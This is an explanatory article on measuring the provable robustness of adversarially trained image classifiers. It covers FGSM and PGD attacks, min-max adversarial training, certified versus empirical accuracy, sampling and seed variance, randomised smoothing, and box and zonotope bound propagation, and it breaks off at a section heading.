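# Measuring the provable robustness of adversarially trained neural networks with sound analysers

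## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and proofs of robustness

Adversarial training aims to make neural networks resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. During training, an algorithm searches for a change to each image that makes the network err, and the network then learns from the altered image. Researchers usually test the finished network by attacking it, and count an image as safe when no attack succeeds. Sound analysers instead analyse all the permitted changes to an image at once, and can prove that none of them alters the network's answer. Developers of these programs compete every year on speed and on the size of network their programs can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

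### Scores and margins

An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into scores, one for each class. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a chain of layers. Layer i takes the previous layer's output, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the result:

$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

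In most of the networks that analysers handle, σ is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Its outputs are the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and constants, together written θ, which then stay fixed.

The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. For an image x with correct label y and scores f,

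$$m(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Suppose a handwritten 3 gets a score of 7.1 for "3", 5.9 for "8" and less for every other digit. The margin is 1.2, so the network classifies the image correctly. If a change to the image brings the margin below zero, the network misclassifies it.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images that differ only slightly from a correctly classified image but receive another label. A random sample of points near an image rarely contains an adversarial example, so the networks can look reliable in ordinary testing.

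In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that starts from a single linear score, w·x, where x is the image and w the weights. Adding a change η to the image shifts the score by w·η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving each pixel by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and weights of average size a, that shift is ε·a·n, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a 28 by 28 image with weights all of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the largest shift is 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. If the sign of each pixel's change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.28. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the same effect to appear.

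### The perturbation set and local robustness

"Small change" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. The usual choice is a ball in the maximum norm, a measure of distance that looks only at the pixel that changed most. The perturbation set of an image x is then

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } i\}$$

This is a cube with sides of length 2ε, centred on x. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also restrict it to the valid pixel range from 0 to 1. Some papers give ε in grey levels from 0 to 255, so "ε = 8" means 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1.

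Goodfellow and colleagues justified this set by arguing that a classifier should not react to changes finer than the precision of the camera or the file format. Liu and colleagues justify it on computational grounds, because the maximum norm leads to linear constraints, which suit the methods that analysers use. But the cube does not describe human perception well. A person barely notices when a photograph is turned by a few degrees, yet many pixels change by far more than ε, so a proof about the cube does not cover such rotations. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list rotations and shifts among the other changes one might allow, and treat the choice of which to allow as an important question of its own.

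A network is locally robust at x if every image in the perturbation set receives x's correct label. In terms of the margin, the condition is

$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(x', y) > 0$$

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also state the problem as a question about the sign of a minimum. Since an image x belongs to its own perturbation set, it is not robust at any radius if the network already misclassifies it. Robustness is local to an image and its neighbours, so the robustness of one test image implies nothing about that of another.

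There are too many neighbours to check one at a time. At ε = 0.1, each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can take between 26 and 51 of the 256 grey levels, depending on how close it is to black or white, so the number of possible images has more than a thousand digits. Kaulen and colleagues note that computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger.

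### Attacks: FGSM and PGD

An attack avoids this difficulty by searching for one bad image instead of examining all of them. It guides the search with the loss L, the number that training is meant to reduce. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In their slides, Mądry and Kolter describe training and attacking as using the same tool on different variables. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed image, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

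The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. It treats the loss as a linear function of the image near x, so that a change δ raises the loss by roughly the gradient times δ. The best choice under the ε limit is the one from the linear example above, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

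FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the result is exactly the worst image in the cube. For a ReLU network, the result may not be the worst, because moving the pixels switches some ReLUs on and others off, so the gradient at x no longer describes the function at the new image. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation, and Kurakin and colleagues refined it by taking several smaller steps.

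Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this repeated attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their method. From the current image, PGD computes a fresh gradient, takes a step of size α, and returns to the perturbation set if the step has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

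The projection Π moves a point to the nearest point of the set. For a cube, this means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. For example, let a pixel have the original value 0.50, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and let PGD start it at 0.53. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.57 and then to 0.61, which the projection clips to 0.60. The attack usually starts at a random point of the cube, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the worst image.

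If PGD finds an image that the network mislabels, the network is not robust at x, and anybody can confirm the error by running the network on that image. But if PGD finds nothing, we can't tell from the attack whether the network is robust at x or the search missed such an image.

A network with one pixel is enough to show this. Let the original value be 0.5, let ε be 0.1, and let the margin be

$$m(x') = 1 - 100 \cdot \max(0,\ x' - 0.58)$$

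Any value above 0.59 makes the margin negative, so adversarial examples exist within the permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6. But below 0.58 the ReLU outputs zero, so the margin is flat, its gradient is zero, and PGD starting from 0.5 never moves. The same attack gives the same result, no movement and a margin of 1, on a second network whose margin is 1 everywhere and which is therefore perfectly robust. Random starts help in this small case, since one start in ten lands above 0.58, where the gradient leads to the error. They help much less if the ReLU stays off until ten separate pixels all lie in the top tenth of their ranges, because a single start then has a one in ten billion chance of activating it.

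Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that one can never be certain that an attack has found the most damaging example, and that their own exploration did not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss. They conjectured only that an attacker who relies solely on gradients will not do significantly better than PGD. Even if that is true, it covers only gradient-based attackers, whereas local robustness concerns every image in the set, including those that a gradient-based search would not find. This is also a practical concern, because later attacks have broken many defences that looked successful when published.

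### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim in a more general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes, D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and E is the average over D. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. This is still the usual formulation, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*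 (2025) adopts it as the general one. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) ranks adversarial training as the most effective defence.

If we could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small enough value would prove that the network is locally robust on the set. When the worst cross-entropy loss over the set is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half on every image in it, so no other class can overtake it.

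PGD does not deliver that maximum. It returns some change δ̂ from the set S, and the loss at one member of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the set:

$$L(\theta,\, x+\hat{\delta},\, y) \ \le\ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Tjeng and colleagues describe the loss that adversarial training minimises as a lower bound on the worst-case loss, in contrast to certified training, which minimises an upper bound. A small upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is also small. However, a network with a PGD loss of 0.1 could have a worst-case loss of 0.1 or of 5, because the PGD loss is only a lower bound.

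Training can therefore reduce its loss either by making the network more robust or by making the search for adversarial images less successful. The second can happen in practice when the search is weak. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained against a single-step attack abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. Researchers prefer to use several PGD steps because they make the search more effective, but the loss it finds is still only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

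The outer step also involves an approximation. In each round, the training algorithm takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each from a new random start, and updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, and relied on experiments to argue that the updates work anyway. The network's robustness therefore needs to be checked after training.

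### Proved, counterexample, undecided

A tool that examines one image can prove that the network is locally robust there, find a counterexample (an image from the perturbation set that the network misclassifies), or leave the case undecided. An attack such as PGD can only do the last two. Its counterexamples are genuine, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, so anyone who treats it as proof may be calling a vulnerable network safe.

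A sound analyser never makes that mistake because, by Liu and colleagues' definition, a property holds whenever the analyser reports that it does. Such analysers usually compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. In the one-pixel network with ε = 0.05, the pixel lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the input of the ReLU lies between −0.13 and −0.03 and its output is zero. The margin is therefore 1 for every permitted value, including those no one has tried. The proof correctly fails for ε = 0.1, where the same reasoning gives a lower bound of −1.

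A sound but incomplete analyser can fail to prove that an image is robust even when it is. For large networks, finding the exact set of possible outputs takes too much computation, so most analysers use a simpler set that contains it. If the smallest margin is 0.3, for example, a lower limit of 0.1 proves the image robust, but a lower limit of −0.2 does not. A program that answered "undecided" for every image would also be sound, so an analyser's usefulness depends on the share of test images it proves robust, called the certified accuracy.

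Some tools report "violated" in such a case, and definitions differ on whether this makes them unsound. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a false "violated" makes a tool incomplete but not unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a sound tool produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. The difference doesn't matter as long as an image is counted as broken only when there is a concrete altered version that the network misclassifies.

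A complete verifier is a sound analyser that, given enough time, settles every case with a proof or a counterexample, so it neither passes a vulnerable image nor fails a robust one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cautions that the solvers many of these verifiers rely on may contain heuristics that break soundness. Running out of time is a more common problem. Tjeng and colleagues point out that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the cases. A longer limit will settle more of them, but an image left undecided may be robust or may have an adversarial example that neither the verifier nor any attack has found.

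## What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which an analyser proves a network robust. Researchers report it alongside three other accuracies, and the four always come in the same order.

### Certified, true, empirical and clean accuracy

For an image x with correct label y, let m(x, y) be the margin on the unaltered image and m\*(x) the smallest margin over the perturbation set. An analyser computes a lower bound on m\*(x), written with an underline below. An attack tries some members of the set. If we count the unaltered image as one of them and write m̂(x) for the lowest margin among the images tried, then

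$$\underline{m}(x) \ \le\ m^*(x) \ \le\ \hat{m}(x) \ \le\ m(x, y)$$

The first inequality holds because the analyser is sound. The second holds because an attack tries only part of the set, and the third because the images it tries include the unaltered one.

Each accuracy is the share of the N test images for which one of these numbers is positive. Certified accuracy, for example, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : \underline{m}(x_i) > 0\}\big|$$

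Whenever one number in the chain is positive, so is every number to its right. Therefore

$$\text{certified} \ \le\ \text{true robust} \ \le\ \text{empirical robust} \ \le\ \text{clean}$$

Numerical errors in the analyser can break the first inequality. The other two hold for any network and any attack.

A proof from any sound analyser is enough to certify an image, so additional analysers can only raise certified accuracy, whereas additional attacks can only lower empirical accuracy. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, combined analysers to test a digit classifier whose true robust accuracy was at most 48%. A slow, precise analyser certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. When they ran a faster, cruder analyser first and used the slow one only on the images it had failed to certify, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. In principle the precise analyser should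 have certified every image that the crude one did, but it failed to converge on some of them. The network was the same throughout, so certified accuracy depends on the analyser and its computing time as well as on the network.

A network can have a high ratio of certified to clean accuracy and still be poor. One that classifies every image as a "3" has a clean accuracy of about 10% on ten equally common digits, and its certified accuracy is the same because no perturbation changes its output. Training methods that raise certified accuracy usually lower clean accuracy somewhat, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at a single setting of this trade-off can mislead. They compare the best combinations of certified and clean accuracy that each method can reach.

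### From 1,000 images to a percentage

Evaluators usually start with the tests that need the least computation. They run the network on the unaltered images and discard those it misclassifies. They then attack the rest and discard every image on which the attack succeeds. A fast analyser tries to prove the remaining images robust, and a complete verifier tries those the analyser could not prove, with a time limit for each image. The certified accuracy is the number of images proved robust divided by the size of the original test set, including the discarded images.

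When Kaulen and colleagues searched for good training settings, they applied three fast bounding methods, starting with the one that needed the least computation. They used each later method only on the images for which the earlier ones had failed to prove robustness. For the most promising networks, they then used α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

A hypothetical network correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test images. PGD finds adversarial examples for 250 of those. The fast analyser proves the network robust on 400 of the remaining 700. The complete verifier proves it robust on another 160, finds counterexamples for 40 and runs out of time on 100.

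| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 50 |
| Broken by PGD | 250 |
| Broken by a counterexample from the verifier | 40 |
| Undecided | 100 |
| Proved robust | 560 |

PGD alone gives an empirical robust accuracy of 70%, and the certified accuracy is 56%. The verifier's 40 counterexamples lower the upper bound from 70% to 66%, so the true robust accuracy on these images lies between 56% and 66%.

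The undecided images were the hardest for the verifier, so there is no reason to expect the same proportion of them to be robust as among the decided images. Of the 600 images that the two programs settled, 560 were robust. Applying that proportion to the 100 undecided images would give about 93 robust ones, but this estimate is not a sound basis for narrowing the range.

Tjeng and colleagues tested a small digit classifier adversarially trained with PGD. Its clean accuracy was 99.04%, and its accuracy under a PGD attack at ε = 0.1 was 95.90%. At the same ε, their verifier found a few more counterexamples, which lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy to 95.79%, and certified 92.79% of the images. It reached its time limit of 1,200 seconds on the remaining 3%.

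Studies do not all calculate certified accuracy in the same way. Bosman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some studies leave out misclassified images. In the invented example, this would raise the certified accuracy from 56% (560 of 1,000) to 59% (560 of 950). Studies also use different names for the measure. Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", a term that more often refers to the result of attacks.

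### Sampling error

The range from 56% to 66% describes these 1,000 images. If they are a random sample of the images that the network will meet, the share in the whole population may be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n images is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For n = 1,000, the sampling error is 3.1 percentage points at p = 0.56 and 2.9 at p = 0.66. Allowing for both this error and the undecided images, the true robust accuracy in the population lies between about 53% and 69%. More computing time can narrow the gap left by undecided images, but reducing the sampling error requires more images.

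At 1,000 seconds each, the 100 undecided images alone take almost 28 hours to process one at a time, so many evaluators verify far fewer than 1,000 images. Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 images of a test set, as did Le and Cao (2026) in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. With 100 images, the margin of error at 56% grows to 9.7 points, so the certified share in the population could be anywhere from 46% to 66%. This range assumes that the order of the images in the file is unrelated to how hard they are.

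Comparing two networks on the same images removes some of the noise, but often not enough. Suppose an analyser certifies 56 of 100 images for one network and 62 for another, with four images certified only for the first and ten only for the second. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those 14 images would still occur about 18% of the time.

### The largest proved radius and the smallest distortion

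Measuring certified accuracy requires choosing a perturbation radius ε in advance. Bosman and colleagues object that this hides how much perturbation each image tolerates. Two networks may have similar accuracies at the chosen radius even if most images tolerate barely more than that radius on one network and several times as much on the other. The researchers therefore measure the critical ε of each image, the largest radius at which the network provably classifies it correctly. A related measure is the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it.

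In theory these two measures differ by an indistinguishably small amount. In practice proofs approach the common value from below and counterexamples approach it from above:

$$\text{largest radius proved} \ \le\ \text{true radius} \ \le\ \text{smallest distortion found}$$

Any complete verifier can narrow down the true radius by repeatedly halving the search range, as Tjeng and colleagues noted, because a proof at one radius covers every smaller radius and a counterexample rules out every larger one. Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for 12 conventionally trained digit classifiers, allowing the verifier an hour per query. If the verifier proves an image robust at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, they record 0.003. If it runs out of time at 0.005 and 0.007 and finds a counterexample only at 0.009, they still record 0.003, but the true radius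 could be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.009. Time-outs and other failures widened the range in this way for 61 of 2,301 pairs of network and image.

With queries run one at a time, the search took an average of 12.7 queries and 2.8 hours of processor time per image, whereas measuring certified accuracy at a fixed radius takes at most one verifier query per image. But the proved radii give the certified accuracy at every ε on the grid, because that accuracy is the share of test images whose proved radius is at least ε.

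Two defences can change places depending on which measure an evaluator picks. In this invented case, an analyser has proved the following radii for two networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved radii | 0.11 for 60% of images, 0.02 for 40% | 0.30 for 50% of images, 0.08 for 50% |
| Certified accuracy at ε = 0.05 | 60% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at ε = 0.10 | 60% | 50% |
| Certified accuracy at ε = 0.20 | 0% | 50% |
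| Mean proved radius | 0.074 | 0.19 |

A is ahead at ε = 0.10 but behind on all the other lines, so a paper that reported only ε = 0.10 would rank A first.

The order of two networks can also reverse when we rank them by attacks instead of proofs. Suppose that an analyser proves an average radius of 0.09 for network C and 0.05 for network D, while the smallest distortions that attacks find average 0.10 for C and 0.15 for D. The true average radius lies between 0.09 and 0.10 for C and between 0.05 and 0.15 for D, so either network could be more robust.

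*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks whose weights and activations take only two values. At the smallest test radius, a network trained with stronger perturbations had higher verified accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD than one trained with weaker perturbations. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would therefore have favored the network with lower verified accuracy.

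In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues measure how often a network fails separately from how badly it fails. Adversarial frequency is the share of images with an adversarial example within ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance from those images to their nearest adversarial example, so a smaller distance is worse. They fine-tuned one copy of a digit classifier on adversarial examples from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, and another on examples they found with their own search. With ε at 20 grey levels (0.078) and distances estimated by the Szegedy attack, the first network failed less often (on 0.99% of images against 1.12%), but its adversarial examples were closer (10.9 grey levels away on average against 12.2).

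Both rankings reversed when they measured the same two networks with their own search. The first network failed on 6.97% of images and the second on 5.03%, at average distances of 12.4 and 11.7 grey levels. Under the older attack, the number of failures differed by 13 images out of 10,000, too few to separate the networks with any confidence, while under the new search it differed by 194. All of these frequencies come from attacks, so the true frequencies are at least as high.

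### What the figure covers

A certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 is also a lower bound for smaller radii, but it gives no guarantee at 0.11 or for any other change outside the cube. Tjeng and colleagues note that their verifier can handle other perturbations, such as blurring, if the altered images form a union of shapes with flat faces. Each such set of images needs its own proofs and has its own certified accuracy.

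The proofs also cover only the images that the evaluator tested. An operator can run the analyser on a new image, but without knowing the correct label can prove only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the set. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) offers a guarantee beyond the tested points, based on checking local robustness on a large enough sample. The required size comes from the theory of ε-nets, which are finite samples that contain at least one point from every region, within a chosen family, whose probability exceeds ε (a value unrelated to the radius). Because the guarantee is statistical, it doesn't replace a proof for a particular new image.

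A test set is also no longer a fair sample for predicting performance on new images once researchers have used it to choose training settings. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as common practice in certified training. They measured its effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by repeating their search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. When they evaluated the resulting networks on the test set, the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy were worse in every case than those from tuning on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods do on new images. The proofs behind the earlier figures remain valid for the test images.

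### Variation between training runs

A certified accuracy describes one trained network with one set of weights. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. Le and Cao studied how much certified accuracy changes when only the seed changes. They trained ten small networks of the same design on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They trained ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping each at 84%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on every network at several very small radii, using the first 100 test images and allowing five minutes per image.

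The digit classifiers' clean accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified accuracy averaged 81.6% at ε = 0.006, 54.3% at ε = 0.007 and 22.3% at ε = 0.008, with standard deviations of 22.3, 28.9 and 20.5 points respectively. The choice of images cannot explain this spread, because even if each network had been tested on its own random 100 images, sampling would have produced a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

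Much of the spread between seeds comes from measuring at a radius where certified accuracy falls steeply. Average certified accuracy drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so networks whose typical radii differ by 0.001 can differ by 30 points. The variation between seeds looks much smaller in terms of radius, at roughly a seventh of the radius.

For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and reached 11.8 points at the largest radius, ε = 0.0009. The lower values are close to what sampling alone could produce with 100 images.

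Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that gives good results on some images does so on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the ten networks' results across the halves. For the digits the correlation was at least 0.966, so the networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second. For the Mars images it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. They take the low values as evidence that a network with a high certified accuracy on one test set may lose its lead on another. That may be so, but with only ten networks and 50 images per half, the estimates are very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the correlation of 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

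Le and Cao then compared these spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and the spread among the digit classifiers is much larger. For the Mars networks, they tested the largest of the six standard deviations and found it significantly above 8.5 points, the second-largest improvement (p = 0.046), but not above 9.85 (p = 0.17). Choosing the largest of six values makes a significant result more likely. The comparison is indirect because their networks had only ordinary training, while the 11 papers study methods for raising certified robustness. Seeds may matter more or less after adversarial or certified training.

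A proof applies to a particular trained network and holds whatever seed was used, so the choice of seed is harmless for an operator who deploys that network. But a single run of each training method is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Le and Cao add that picking the best seed after verification amounts to tuning on the test set.

### Randomised smoothing

At least one of the 11 papers in Le and Cao's survey certifies its networks by randomised smoothing. This method also yields a "certified accuracy", but the certificate is of a different kind. It starts from an ordinary network f and builds a new classifier g, which answers with the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

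$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is normally distributed noise, independent for each pixel, with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the correct class on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the share can fall at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. The share stays above one half, and g keeps its answer, as long as d is smaller than

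$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The method does not need to analyse the layers of f, so it works on networks far too large for most sound analysers.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. If σ is 0.25 and f classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a Euclidean ball of this radius contains the maximum-norm cube only up to ε = 0.011. The certificate also has a chance of up to one in a thousand of being false because the sample was misleading. Across 1,000 test images, that means at most one false certificate on average, whereas a sound analyser issues none as long as its arithmetic is correct.

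The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the adversarially trained network f inside it may still have adversarial examples within the radius R. To benefit from the certificate, an operator has to deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction and accepting a small chance that sampling gives the wrong answer. The certified accuracy of g therefore can't be used as the certified accuracy of f.

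## How an analyser bounds a network's outputs

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues showed in *AI2* (2018) how to bound the margin over a whole perturbation set for networks with thousands of neurons. In one example, an attacker may brighten 84 pixels of a handwritten 8. Their analyser, also called AI2, proved in a single pass that a convolutional network classifies every resulting image as an 8.

AI2 uses abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for proving facts about a program without running it on each input. The analyser first encloses all the permitted images in one geometric shape. For each layer, it computes a new shape that contains every output the layer can produce from points in the previous shape. Finally, it checks whether the margin is positive throughout the last shape.

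### Soundness from layer to layer

Let A be a shape, f a layer, f(A) the set of outputs that the layer really produces from points in A, and f#(A) the shape that the analyser computes. The analyser's rule for the layer is sound if

$$f(A) \subseteq f^{\#}(A) \quad \text{for every shape } A$$

The computed shape may also contain spurious points, which no input produces, but it must not leave out any real output.

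This condition concerns one layer, and it carries over to any number of them. Suppose that layer f₂ follows layer f₁. The real outputs of f₁ all lie in f₁#(A). Feeding f₂ a larger set can only add outputs, and f₂# encloses everything that f₂ produces from that larger set, so

$$f_2(f_1(A)) \ \subseteq\ f_2(f_1^{\#}(A)) \ \subseteq\ f_2^{\#}(f_1^{\#}(A))$$

An analyser's designers need to prove soundness only once for each kind of layer. Most networks in this field need two rules, one for the affine step (multiplying by weights and adding constants) and one for the ReLU. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image. This is still an affine step, so the affine rule covers it.

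If the final shape contains a point where the margin is not positive, the image stays undecided, because that point may be spurious.

The number of spurious points depends on the kind of shape. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope (a symmetrical shape with flat sides) contains seven, and the polyhedron contains five. If a layer computes y = 2x₁ − x₂, the lowest value of y on the four real points is −1. The polyhedron gives exactly this lower bound, while the zonotope gives −2 and the box gives −3.

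Analysis with general polyhedra is too slow. In Gehr and colleagues' tests, it took several days even on the smallest networks, which had 60 hidden neurons. Practical analysers use boxes, zonotopes or a restricted kind of polyhedron instead.

### Boxes

A box gives each neuron an interval [l, u] and nothing else. For an affine step with weights W and constants b, the lowest possible value of neuron i combines the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights:

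$$l'_i = b_i + \sum_j \big(\max(W_{ij}, 0)\, l_j + \min(W_{ij}, 0)\, u_j\big)$$

Swapping l and u on the right-hand side gives the upper bound. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and this rule also covers unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either negative or positive.

Analysing a network with boxes takes about as long as running it twice, because the analyser can propagate the midpoints of the intervals through the weights and the half-widths through the absolute values of the weights.

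A network with one input shows where the bounds become loose. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x + 2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

The input of the first ReLU lies between 1 and 3, so h₁ does too. The input of the second lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The box lower bound on the margin is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive.

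But h₁ equals 1 only when x = −1, and h₂ equals 1 only when x = 1, so no input produces the pair h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1. The box includes that pair because two separate intervals don't capture the neurons' shared dependence on x. The real margin is 1.5 when x is positive and 1.5 + x when x is negative, so its minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust.

Both intervals in this example are exact, and the error appears only when the last layer subtracts one neuron from the other. In deeper networks such errors multiply. Take two layers of 200 neurons on 200 inputs, where every weight is randomly 0.05 or −0.05 and every ReLU is active. Each layer multiplies the half-width of the intervals by 200 × 0.05 = 10, so a half-width of ε at the input becomes 100ε. But the two layers form a single linear function, in which an input's effects on an output along different paths mostly cancel. The true half-width is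 about 5.6ε, so the box is roughly 18 times too wide. Some training methods limit this growth by adding box bounds to the loss.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of what neurons have in common. It writes the value of each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, e₁ to e_p, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

$$\hat{h} = a_0 + a_1 e_1 + \dots + a_p e_p$$

The neuron's value then lies within |a₁| + … + |a_p| of a₀. At the input, each pixel has its own noise symbol with coefficient ε. When two neurons depend on the same pixel, their expressions contain the same symbol, and the shared part cancels if a later layer subtracts one neuron from the other.

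In an affine step, the analyser multiplies the centres and each symbol's coefficients by the weights, then adds the constants to the centres. This step is exact, so it introduces no spurious points.

A stable ReLU is exact too, since it either leaves the expression unchanged or replaces it with zero. An unstable ReLU bends at zero, and no zonotope can follow the bend. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), enclose it in a band between two parallel lines. They showed that, among all such bands, the one with the smallest area leads to this rule, where ẑ is the expression for the ReLU's input and [l, u] is its range:

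$$\hat{h} = \lambda \hat{z} + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}$$

The upper edge of the band joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower edge is parallel to it and passes through the origin. The new symbol e_new can move the output anywhere between the two edges.

In the example, x = e₁ and h₁ = 2 + e₁. For h₂ the range is [−1, 1], so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, which gives h₂ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂. The margin is then

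$$m = 1.25 + 0.5 e_1 - 0.25 e_2 \ \ge\ 1.25 - 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.5$$

The zonotope proves the network robust because half of the e₁ in h₁ cancels against the e₁ in h₂.

The bounds are loose partly because the band includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. The band's lower edge is negative whenever the ReLU's input is negative, so for an input between −3 and 1, the band reaches down to −0.75. The new symbols also loosen the bounds because each one varies independently of all the others, whereas the real gap between a ReLU and its band depends on the same pixels as everything else in the network.

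With n neurons in each layer and p noise symbols, an affine step takes about n²p multiplications, or p times as many as running the layer once. Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so the analysis slows down as the radius grows and more ReLUs become unstable. Singh and colleagues' analyser, DeepZ, took an average of 133 seconds per image at ε = 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons.

### AI2's ReLU step

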